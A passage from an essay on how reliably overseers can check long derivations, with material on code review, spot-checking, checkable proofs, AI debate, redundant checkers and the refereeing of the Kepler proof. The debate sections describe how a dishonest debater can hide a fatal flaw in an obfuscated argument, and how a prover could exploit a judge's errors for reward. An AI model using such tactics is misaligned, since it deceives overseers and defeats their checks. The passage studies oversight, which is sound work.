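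Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities in this experiment also tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may find more defects partly because they are quicker to object. An overseer who picks the checker with the lowest miss rate may therefore get one with a high false-alarm rate. The overseer should test the checker on sound steps as well as faulty ones before relying on it.

### Why a steady revert rate says little about missed defects

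People wrote the programs in these experiments and made or chose the defects, so miss rates may differ for AI-written code. A company whose programmers use AI tools may be tempted to use the revert rate, the share of changes that the team later undoes, to judge whether its reviewers are keeping up with the extra code.

Suppose programmers submit 1,000 changes a month, and 100 of them are defective. Reviewers miss 40 of the defective changes, and the team later reverts 10 of those. The programmers then start using an AI tool and submit twice as many changes:

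| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective changes | 100 | 200 |
| Defective changes that reviewers miss | 40 | 160 |
| Changes that the team later reverts | 10 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 80% |

In this example, the revert rate doesn't change even though the miss rate doubles and four times as many defective changes get through. The team reverted a quarter of the missed defects before it had the tool and an eighth afterwards. That could happen because people have less time to investigate each problem, or because they correct defects with new changes instead of reverting the old ones. Some defects also take a long time to cause trouble.

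A steady merge rate, the share of changes that reviewers eventually accept, would not answer the question either, because reviewers can ask for revisions and then accept a change whether or not they have found all of its defects. Reverts, like errata in mathematics, reflect only the faults that somebody noticed and acted on. The company would learn more by planting known defects in AI-written code, if those defects resembled the mistakes the AI system makes.

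### How far does the comparison with derivations hold?

Some of the defects in these experiments are unlike faulty steps in a derivation. To object to MD5, a reviewer has to know that attackers can break it, which they cannot work out from the code. Several participants who missed it said they lacked the knowledge. A derivation with no gaps states its premises, so a checker needs fewer outside facts and might miss fewer faults. The negative number of holiday days is more like a faulty step, because anyone who thought of that case could work out the consequence from the code alone.

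A person checking a derivation also knows that the task is to find faulty steps, so the 88 per cent miss rate among participants without instructions is probably too high for a checker who examines each step. It may be closer to the rate for an overseer who reads a derivation mainly to understand its conclusion. The results after the warning in the holiday experiment may underestimate how often checkers miss errors, because those participants knew there was something to find.

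The online participants were volunteers, which could bias the results in either direction. Of the 522 people who opened the online experiment, 357 did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. But missing a defect would not have harmed anyone, and people may read more carefully when they are responsible for the outcome.

A more basic difference is that programmers can run their code. Runeson and colleagues had each student test one program by running it and inspect another by reading it. In the three experiments, students found 36, 33 and 9 per cent of the faults by running the programs, and 27, 33 and 27 per cent by reading them. So in a session of two or three hours, running a program is not reliably better than reading it. But a wrong output can reveal a fault in a line that every reader thought was correct. Users may also come across defects after the review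 that the reviewers missed.

An overseer usually can't run a derivation. They can test some of its statements on examples, as Weber's mathematicians did, but many are too general or abstract for a few examples to be convincing. Checking a formal version with a program such as Lean would be closer to a test, but someone would have to write that version first.

Software can also tolerate defects that remain after a review. In the project of about 700,000 lines, code inspections found 64 per cent of the defects and testing found 38 per cent. Inspection would leave 36 of every 100 defects, and if testing then found 38 per cent of those, about 22 would remain. A program with 22 defects may still do most of what its users want, but a single faulty step makes a derivation unsound, so a miss rate that is acceptable for software can be far too high for a derivation.

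The formula for the residual error rate, r, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a checker misses 46 per cent of faulty steps, like the participants who had only the security instruction, and raises no false alarms. The step error rate, e, must be assumed, because experimenters who plant defects choose how many to plant. If e is 1 per cent, r is 0.46 per cent, and a derivation of 100 steps that passes the check has a 63 per cent chance of being sound. The chance is 37 per cent for an unchecked derivation and 82 per cent with a checker who misses only one fault in five. With the checker who misses 46 per cent, the chance reaches 95 per cent only if the author makes no more than about one faulty step in 900.

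If the checker misses 30 per cent of errors, as the Osaka students with checklists did, the chance that the derivation is sound rises to 74 per cent. If the checker misses 73 per cent, as reviewers did in two of the three experiments with short programs, the chance falls to 48 per cent.

The answer depends just as much on e. The two programs with naturally occurring faults each had nine faults in about 200 lines, or one in every 22. A line of code isn't a step in a derivation, and one programmer's mistakes are weak evidence of how often another author goes wrong. But if an author's steps were faulty that often, a 100-step derivation that passed the checker with the 46 per cent miss rate would have about a 12 per cent chance of being sound.

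## Can a checker look at only a sample of the steps?

An overseer who doesn't have time to read a whole derivation could check some of the steps and judge the rest by what they find. Spot-checking is a good way to estimate how often an author makes mistakes, but it can't reliably show whether a particular derivation is sound, because a single faulty step will usually be outside the sample.

### The chance of catching a fault

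Suppose that one of a derivation's n steps is faulty and a checker examines k steps chosen at random. The sample contains the faulty step with probability k/n, and the checker then catches it with probability 1 − m, where m is the miss rate. So

P(caught) = (k/n)(1 − m)

If one step in a 1,000-step derivation is faulty, a random sample of 100 steps has a 10 per cent chance of including it. A checker who misses 20 per cent of the faults they read therefore has a 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent, chance of finding it, so a sample with no faults found is weak evidence that the derivation is sound. If the derivation was equally likely to be sound or to contain one fault, such a sample raises the chance that it is sound from 50 to 52 per cent. Reading all 1,000 steps without finding a fault would raise it to 83 per cent.

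The same sample is much better at detecting a careless author:

| Faulty steps among 1,000 | Sample of 100 contains at least one | Checker catches at least one (m = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% |
| 20 | 88% | 81% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 98.6% |

These figures don't depend on where the faults are, because the checker chooses the steps at random. Fifty faults in a single passage are as likely to be found as fifty scattered ones, provided they are equally easy to recognise.

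If a checker reads 100 steps of the 1,000-step derivation in the running example and finds no errors, the chance that the whole derivation is sound rises from one in 23,000 to about one in 10,000. Reading all 1,000 steps and finding no errors would raise it to 13 per cent. The sample helps so little because the other 900 steps are as likely to be faulty as before.

### What a clean sample does establish

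If 3 per cent of an author's steps were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faults only about 5 per cent of the time. A clean sample of 100 therefore rules out a fault rate above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the upper limit after k clean steps is about 3/k.

In a derivation of 1,000 steps, a limit of 3 per cent means that there are probably no more than 30 faulty steps. That error rate might be good enough for a table of city populations, but a derivation is sound only if it has no faulty steps. The limit also assumes a perfect checker, and it rises to about 37 faulty steps if the checker misses one fault in five.

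A sample would have to be very large to justify confidence in a long derivation. To be 95 per cent confident that 1,000 steps are all correct, an overseer needs the author's fault rate to be below 0.005 per cent. Showing this would take about 60,000 checked steps in a row without a fault, even with a perfect checker. One derivation doesn't have enough steps, but the overseer could sample 100 steps from each of 600 derivations by the same author. The results would apply to a new derivation only if its steps were about as difficult as the earlier ones.

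Finding a fault is more informative than finding none. One confirmed fault shows that the derivation is unsound as written, so the overseer can send it back without reading the rest. The overseer can therefore save time by spot-checking derivations first and then reading in full only those that pass.

### Choosing the steps by risk

A checker can try to do better than random sampling by reading the steps that seem most likely to be faulty, as referees do when they turn to the passages where they expect trouble. The earlier example with 90 easy steps (e = 0.1%, m = 5%) and 10 hard ones (e = 9.1%, m = 60%) shows how much this can help.

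| Steps the checker reads | Chance that the derivation is sound if the checker finds no fault |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Ten at random | 37% |
| The ten hard steps | 51% |
| Ten easy steps, mistaken for the hard ones | 36% |
| All 100 | 56% |

A checker who can identify the hard steps can read a tenth of the derivation and get more than three quarters of the benefit of reading it all. A checker who picks the wrong ten steps gets almost none of that benefit. They will also overestimate the chance that the derivation is correct, putting it at 51 per cent when it is really 36, and they won't discover that they chose the wrong steps just because they found no errors in them.

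This misjudgement is easy to make. In the 2 = 1 puzzle, the faulty cancellation looks as routine as the lines around it, so a checker who read only the difficult-looking steps would probably skip it.

The value of reading a step depends on e(1 − m), the chance that the step is faulty and the checker would notice, rather than on difficulty alone. In the example, this is about 3.6 per cent for a hard step and 0.1 per cent for an easy one, so the hard steps are worth reading first. But if the checker missed 99.5 per cent of the faults in hard steps, reading the easy steps would be a better use of their time. When the checker cannot judge a step, it is better to find someone who can, or to ask the author for a more detailed argument.

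A checker can test their judgment of which steps are risky by also reading a few random steps from the part they planned to skip. One derivation is unlikely to be enough, but over many derivations these extra steps would show whether errors often occur where the checker did not expect them.

### Proofs that a computer can check by sampling

Sampling works badly on an ordinary derivation because a fault can affect one step and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Computer scientists have found a way to write formal proofs that avoids this problem. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) explains that random consistency checks can reveal errors in a proof if its author chooses the format carefully.

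In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed that a computer can convert any formal proof into such a format. They were partly motivated by proofs too large for one person to check, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, which ran to an estimated 15,000 pages by many mathematicians. The time needed to check a converted proof grows very slowly with its length, as a fixed power of the logarithm.

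In *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, Arora, Lund and colleagues showed that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits (zeros and ones), however long the proof is. Their verifier, a program that picks the bits at random, always accepts a correct proof in the right format. If the claim is false, it rejects any supposed proof at least half the time. When the test is repeated with fresh random choices, a false claim survives 10 rounds less than one time in 1,000 and 20 rounds less than one time in a million.

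Harsha and Sudan, in *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, give a version in which the checker reads only 16 bits per round and rejects false claims almost half the time. Ten rounds would take 160 bits, but the proof must first be rewritten in a form somewhat longer than the cube of its original length. A proof of a million bits would grow to at least about 10¹⁸ bits.

#### How the format spreads a fault

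The method relies on a property of polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x + 1. Two different polynomials of low degree (with no high powers) can agree at only a few points. For example, two different straight lines meet at most once. If someone lists the heights of the wrong line at 1,000 points, comparing the list with the right line at one random point will reveal the error at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

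The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Holographic proof* sketches how to give a whole proof this property. A computer first turns the proof into a colouring of a standard network, in which only certain pairs of colours may be neighbours. A faulty step becomes a forbidden pair. The computer then treats the colours as values of a low-degree polynomial and calculates the polynomial's values at many more points. It combines the rules about neighbours into one large sum of squares, which is zero only if there are no forbidden pairs.

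The finished proof includes partial sums that lead up to this total. A single forbidden pair makes the true total greater than zero, so an author who claims it is zero must falsify some partial sums. Since these sums must follow low-degree polynomials, a false version differs from the true one almost everywhere. The verifier checks at random points that the sums follow such polynomials and agree with each other.

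#### Why an ordinary argument can't use it

The claim has to be completely formal and self-contained. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the example of the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve divides the plane into two parts. A formal statement of this one-line theorem has to include definitions from several branches of mathematics and the rules of logic, which makes it as long as a book.

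The claim also needs an encoding that makes small changes detectable. Otherwise an author could present a claim with a correct proof of a slightly different one, and a verifier who read only a few bits wouldn't notice the substitution.

A derivation written for people has neither feature. Someone would have to formalise it first, and then a program such as Lean could check every step. Sampling would then save computing time, which overseers are rarely short of. Babai and colleagues instead had in mind one small, reliable computer monitoring a group of supercomputers running unreliable software.

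Even then, if the verifier has a good chance of accepting, we know only that the claim has a correct proof. The submitted version may still contain minor errors that a computer could correct from the surrounding bits.

### Letting a critic choose the step

AI debate is another way to avoid reading everything. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question by taking turns making short statements. A human then judges which gave the most true and useful information.

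One system defends the derivation, and the other acts as a critic that tries to show the judge a faulty step. The critic can narrow the search in stages, for example by claiming that the fault is in the second half, then in a particular quarter. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 steps to one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a program. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the calculation, and the critic disputes one step, which uses a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by checking which version the program uses, without understanding the rest of the code.

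If c is the chance that the critic can locate a fault, and m is the chance that the judge misses it when reading that step, the judge catches the fault with probability c(1 − m). With c at 90 per cent and m at 20 per cent, that is 72 per cent. Without a critic to choose the step, a judge who read one random step out of 1,000 would catch a single fault only 0.08 per cent of the time.

#### When the judge gets the step wrong

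The outcome of a debate can depend on one judgement, so if the critic points to a real fault and the judge doesn't see it, the unsound derivation passes. The critic's explanation may help the judge, but in the experiment by Inglis and colleagues, most mathematicians who had accepted an argument didn't change their minds when they saw an objection to it.

The judge can also uphold an objection to a sound step. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the judge would wrongly reject about ten steps in a sound derivation of 1,000. The critic chooses which step to challenge, so a critic who could predict these mistakes would win almost every time, unless the author's reply changed the judge's mind. The judge's average error rate on random steps is therefore a poor guide to how often they will decide debates correctly.

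### Arguments in which nobody can find the fault

A critic who knows that a conclusion is false may still be unable to say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human judges and debaters, mostly about physics questions, and reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

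Their simplest example uses a very large number whose factors nobody knows how to find. An honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and is therefore prime. At least one of these claims must be false, but the critic can't tell which without finding a factor. If the dishonest debater splits the claims into smaller ranges, the critic has the same problem with each range.

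Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports their answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has a collection of plausible false claims to build on.

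The critic can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere and that any given step has a small chance of being the faulty one. A dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is correct. A step the judge checks will always be sound in the correct argument and nearly always be sound in the flawed one, so the check rarely helps the judge tell them apart.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. A long derivation meets neither condition, because a random search is likely to miss a single flaw and one flaw can invalidate the conclusion.

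Small errors by the judge add to the problem. When Barnes and Christiano wrote honest arguments for two of the physics questions, the debaters' probabilities for individual claims were very close together. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. A judge who is wrong about one claim in 50 can't reliably make such fine distinctions.

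### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the fault. In their version, a prover breaks the main claim into a few subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that the human judge can answer. The prover gains when it correctly identifies an error in an estimate and loses when it gets the direction of the error wrong.

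Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, the prover is right nine times out of ten, but gains only 0.1 each time because the estimate was close. One time in ten, the subclaim is false and the prover loses 0.9. These gains and losses cancel on average, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the fault.

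Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover, with computation comparable to the prover's. The result is about training, because the rules reward correct answers over many questions. It doesn't guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict on a particular derivation.

#### The stability assumption

An honest prover has a harder time, because the estimator can cast doubt on a correct argument by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's estimated chance of having the wrong answer is at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the resulting chance of a wrong answer to the main claim is never more than ρ × ε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the main claim.

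For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the main claim is that a majority did. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong for the claim to be false, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

If a derivation's conclusion needs all q subclaims and each has a chance ε of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as q × ε. So ρ equals q, the highest value the definition allows.

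This removes the prover-estimator method's main advantage. With d rounds of splitting, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, compared with q^d if the debaters chose subclaims at random. For a derivation of about 1,000 steps that the debaters split in half ten times, both numbers are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the method is no better than choosing at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise that their method may not suit mathematical proofs. They suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean and keep debate for claims based on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Their own paper shows why a formal check might be useful, because an earlier version had an error in its main theorem. The error came from how that version defined stability, and three of the authors later found and fixed it.

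#### What the judge's errors do to the guarantee

The proof of the guarantee treats the human judge's answers as correct. If a judge would wrongly reject ten steps of a sound derivation, the derivation counts as unsound, and the rules reward an estimator who predicts this. A faulty step that the judge would pass counts as sound. At best, the debaters learn to predict the judge's answers, including the mistakes.

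Occasional random errors by the judge also matter, because the stakes are highest in the last round, when the judge decides. With ρ at 2 and ten levels of splitting, the prover's reward for a correct initial answer is 1/2,048 of the most that either side can win in the last round. If the judge rejects 1 per cent of true claims at random and the estimator hasn't allowed for this, a prover can gain 0.01 on average by saying that the estimate for a true claim is too high, which is about 20 times the reward for answering the original question correctly. An estimator can prevent this by lowering its estimates to match the judge's error rate, but these reductions compound in a long derivation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors by human judges to future work.

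## How much do additional checkers help?

An overseer who can't lower one checker's miss rate can ask several people to check the same steps. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, expresses the usual view that more independent verifiers clearly give more confidence in a theorem. He also quotes the mathematician Calude, who asked how many would be enough and pointed out that all of them could be wrong. How much additional checkers help depends on how often they miss the same faults.

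### If checkers miss faults independently

If each of k checkers independently misses a fault with probability m, the probability that they all miss it is m^k. If m is 30 per cent, as it was for the Osaka students with checklists, two checkers together miss 9 per cent of faults, three miss 2.7 per cent and five miss 0.24 per cent.

These figures assume that a single objection is enough to stop a step from passing. False alarms then accumulate too, because a sound step passes only if nobody objects to it. The combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)^k, which is roughly k times f when f is small. The overseer could instead reject a step only if most of the checkers object. The table compares the two rules when m is 30 per cent and f is 1 per cent:

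| | Faulty steps that pass | Sound steps rejected | Sound 100-step derivations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30% | 1% | 37% |
| Three checkers, one objection is enough | 2.7% | 3% | 5% |
| Three checkers, majority vote | 22% | 0.03% | 97% |

A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets through most of the faults that a single checker would miss, because two people have to notice the same fault. If each checker misses more than half of all faults, a majority vote catches fewer of them than one person would. With a miss rate of 73 per cent, as in two of the experiments with short programs, a majority of three would pass 82 per cent of faulty steps.

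For a long derivation, investigating every objection makes more sense than counting votes. This takes time, because three checkers would object to about 30 sound steps in 1,000. The overseer may also dismiss some correct objections, and dismissing one in ten of the faults that the checkers find would raise the combined miss rate from 2.7 to about 12 per cent.

### Faults that nobody can see

Some faults may be invisible to every available checker, perhaps because they all learned the same incorrect version of a theorem. Suppose that 10 per cent of faults are invisible in this way and that each checker's overall miss rate is still 30 per cent. Each checker must then miss about 22 per cent of the visible faults, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 is 0.3. The chance that k checkers all miss a fault is

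0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222^k

This gives 14 per cent for two checkers and 11 per cent for three. Adding more checkers cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent.

Each extra checker helps less than the one before because a larger share of the remaining faults are ones that no checker can see. The second checker misses 30 per cent of all faults but 48 per cent of those the first missed. The third misses 76 per cent of those the first two missed. Someone who measured each checker separately would find that each misses 30 per cent of faults, and could wrongly conclude that the three together miss only 2.7 per cent.

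### Why differences in difficulty matter

Checkers who never communicate can still miss the same faults, even if each fault has some chance of being caught. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved the equivalent result for N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority answer.

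They illustrate the idea with two coins. Each coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 per cent chance under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25 per cent of the time. The true figure is 26 per cent, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². It is higher because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

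For checkers, the difficulty of a fault plays the part of the condition. Let m now be the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses a particular fault, so that m is higher for harder faults. Two checkers chosen separately both miss that fault with chance m². Averaged over all the faults, this is

E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m)

where E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much m differs between faults. Independence would give only (E[m])². The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. So two checkers miss the same fault more often than independence predicts whenever some faults are harder than others.

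For example, suppose checkers miss half of the faults 10 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is 30 per cent, with a variance of 0.04. Two checkers together then miss 13 per cent of faults, instead of the 9 per cent they would miss if every fault had the average miss rate. Three miss 6.3 per cent instead of 2.7.

Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate doesn't imply independent failures, so choosing excellent checkers doesn't avoid the problem. In one of their examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would reduce the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With their assumed mix of easy and hard inputs, it falls by a factor of only about 100. They had no measurements of how difficulty really varies, so the example only shows how large the effect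 could be.

Adding voters can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60 per cent of checkers miss a certain fault, it gets past a majority of three 65 per cent of the time and a majority of five 68 per cent of the time. With a large enough panel, it is almost certain to pass. If one objection is enough to reject the work, an extra checker can't make a fault more likely to pass unless the others become less careful.

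### The effect on a derivation of 1,000 steps

We can use these combined miss rates in the formula for the residual error rate, r, to find the chance that a 1,000-step derivation is sound after every checker has passed every step. The next table gives this chance when the step error rate, e, is 1 per cent, there are no false alarms, and each checker misses 30 per cent of faults overall.

| Checkers | All faults equally hard | Half missed 10% of the time, half 50% | One fault in ten invisible |
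|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 76% | 53% | 33% |
| 5 | 98% | 85% | 36% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 36% |

If some faults are merely harder to find than others, the overseer needs more checkers but can still reach high confidence that the derivation is sound. If one fault in ten is invisible to every checker, that confidence never exceeds 36 per cent, because a derivation of this length contains about one invisible fault on average. Reaching 95 per cent, even with unlimited checkers, would require that no more than about 0.5 per cent of faults be invisible. If the invisible share stayed at one in ten, the author could make a mistake in at most about one step in 1,950.

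It is hard to find out which column applies. Five independent checkers would together miss 0.24 per cent of faults, and confirming such a low rate would take about 1,200 planted faults with none missed by all five. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

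### An experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been extensively tested.

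Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect a little under 130 cases with two or more failures, given their individual failure rates.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and some of these shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not always when a computer rounds the numbers. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer considered only one of the two angles that a straight line can produce.

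Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for why different programmers end up with the same mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Or programmers may make many different mistakes, but compilers and tests catch the unusual ones more easily, so the common ones are more likely to remain. If the same is true of derivations, an author's careful check could leave the faults that other checkers are also likely to miss.

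Knight and Leveson's experiment is open to several objections, most of which they discuss. The programmers were students, and 21 of them had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, but the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made some of the same mistakes as others. Similar training doesn't seem to explain the results either, since the shared faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and they accept that the result may not extend to other applications.

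Redundancy can still be useful, because a second program would have exposed the great majority of the first one's failures. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same case about 1.8 per cent of the time. That is about 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07 per cent, so independent failure is a poor assumption.

The participants in this experiment wrote programs rather than checking someone else's, so it is most relevant to an overseer who asks two people to derive a result separately and compares their answers. Even if the answers agree, both people may have made the same mistake.

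### Adding reviewers in industry

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) varied the number of reviewers in 88 inspections of code for a new compiler. Professional developers at the telephone equipment company Lucent carried out the inspections over 18 months. For each one, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to a team and used either one team or two. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

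Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Two teams of two did no better than one team of four, and two separate reviewers did no better than one team of two. Repairing defects between sessions did not reliably improve the results either, and it made the process considerably longer for teams of two.

Shared blind spots don't seem to explain this, because reviewers in the same team seldom found the same defects. In most teams, no two people found the same defect during individual preparation. Four people who find different defects should find more than two people do. Porter and colleagues looked for an explanation in the team meetings. Larger teams didn't discover more new defects there, and they dismissed a larger share of the issues that members had raised beforehand. Some of the dismissed issues may have been real defects.

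The experiment may also have failed to detect a benefit. Only 13 inspections used a team of four, and nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained, so a team that happened to get cleaner code would seem to have missed more. A second analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, found that the type and amount of code, and the presence of two particular reviewers, affected how many defects were detected much more than team structure did. It concluded that better ways of finding defects would help more than reorganising the teams.

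An overseer with several checkers can avoid one of these problems by collecting each checker's objections separately before any discussion. The author should then answer every objection, even if the other checkers think it is mistaken.

### Do people check less carefully when others are checking too?

A checker who expects someone else to catch mistakes may make less effort, which could cancel the benefit of a second person. If one checker working alone misses 30 per cent of faults, two checkers who miss faults independently and at the same rate do better only if that rate is below about 55 per cent. At 50 per cent each, they would together miss 25 per cent, a small improvement for twice the work.

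The Lucent experiment provides some indirect evidence. During individual preparation, reviewers in teams of four found about as many defects per line as those in teams of two, so there is no sign that people checked less carefully in larger teams. But everyone in this comparison knew that at least one colleague was reading the same code. A better test would be to give people the same derivation with the same planted faults and tell only some of them that someone else would check it afterwards.

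### Deciding whether to check again

In software engineering, reinspection is a search for defects that an earlier inspection missed. El Emam and Laitenberger found that companies rarely do it. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, over half of the respondents had never reinspected anything, and at AT&T some modules went without a second inspection even though the data supported doing one.

It is hard to tell from one inspection whether another would be worthwhile. Finding unusually few defects could mean that the document is good or that the inspectors did a poor job. If two people have worked separately, the overlap between their findings helps estimate the total number of defects. Biologists count animals in a similar way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

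Suppose that both checkers find c faults, only the first finds a more, and only the second finds b more. If their misses are independent, the second checker should catch the same proportion of the faults that the first missed as of those that the first found. The estimated number that both missed is then

a × b / c

For example, if both checkers find the same 12 faults, the first alone finds 6 more, and the second alone finds 4 more, the formula gives an estimate of about 2 remaining faults. A software company might accept that estimate, but for a derivation it is a good reason to check again.

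The formula leaves out faults that neither checker can see. Suppose there are 100 faults, of which 10 per cent are invisible, as before. On average, the two checkers would find 54.4 faults in common, and each would find another 15.6 that the other missed. The formula would give an estimate of 4.4 remaining faults, but the true number would be 14.4, because the 10 invisible faults also remain. A low estimate is therefore evidence only about the kinds of fault that these checkers can find.

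It also fails when the checkers share no findings, because c is then zero. This happened often enough at Lucent that Porter and colleagues did not use the method. El Emam and Laitenberger tested six versions of it in simulated inspections with two inspectors. The best version allowed the inspectors to differ in ability and led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

### Refereeing the proof of the Kepler conjecture

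One of the largest attempts to check a proof with many referees concerned the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which shops often stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. According to the online magazine Plus, it contained 250 pages of conventional argument and more than three gigabytes of computer code and data.

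*Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 experts to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and they began work in 1999. They did most of the reviewing in a seminar at Eötvös University in Hungary over three years, according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2009). After four years, the panel gave up. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, but the panel could not certify it completely. The editor Robert MacPherson had hoped for a full verification and said that they had failed.

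The referees had not found a fatal flaw. They had checked many parts carefully without finding errors, but lacked the time and energy to verify everything, according to an account from Cambridge University Press. MacPherson told Hales in a letter, quoted in a National Academies book, that the referees had "run out of energy". He wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led to a definite answer.

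The panel, like a single referee who reads selectively, was bound to miss any faults in the parts nobody checked. The 99 per cent figure was the chief referee's judgement and wasn't calculated from measured error rates. It may have been reasonable, but we can't infer from it how often a panel like this misses a fault.

The full proof appeared in 2006, though the referees had not fully certified it. Hales had already announced a project in 2003 to write a version that computers could check. People preparing for the project found an incomplete argument in the published proof, and *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* lists the corrections. Computer programs eventually checked a complete formal version, which *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes.

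### Making checkers less alike

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to checkers chosen at random from the same population, so an overseer who chooses them deliberately may do better. Two checkers who each miss 30 per cent of faults would together miss none if they never missed the same fault. An overseer can't count on finding such a pair, but even one checker with different weaknesses can still help a great deal.

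In the earlier case where one fault in ten is invisible, three similar checkers give a 1,000-step derivation a 33 per cent chance of being sound. Replacing one of them with someone who misses 22 per cent of faults, whether or not the others can see them, lowers the combined miss rate from 11 to about 3 per cent and raises the chance that the derivation is sound to 72 per cent. Adding more similar checkers instead would raise it to at most 36 per cent.

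#### Different training

Knight and Leveson's results suggest that ordinary differences in background are not enough to prevent shared mistakes. Their programmers came from two universities, and those with degrees had studied subjects including mathematics, biology and astronomy, but they still made many of the same mistakes. Hardware engineers look for ways in which all the copies of a component could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance differences. An overseer could similarly study which faults past checkers missed together and choose a new checker whose training covers those faults.

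#### Different instructions

The overseer could also tell each checker to look for a different kind of fault. Reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues found far more security defects when they knew to look for them. But assigning each kind of fault to only one person removes the redundancy. If each of three specialists misses 10 per cent of the faults in their own area and ignores the rest, the team misses 10 per cent overall. Three independent general readers who each miss 30 per cent would together miss only 2.7 per cent. Specialists are more useful alongside general readers than in place of them, unless the general readers share large blind spots.

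#### Deriving the result again

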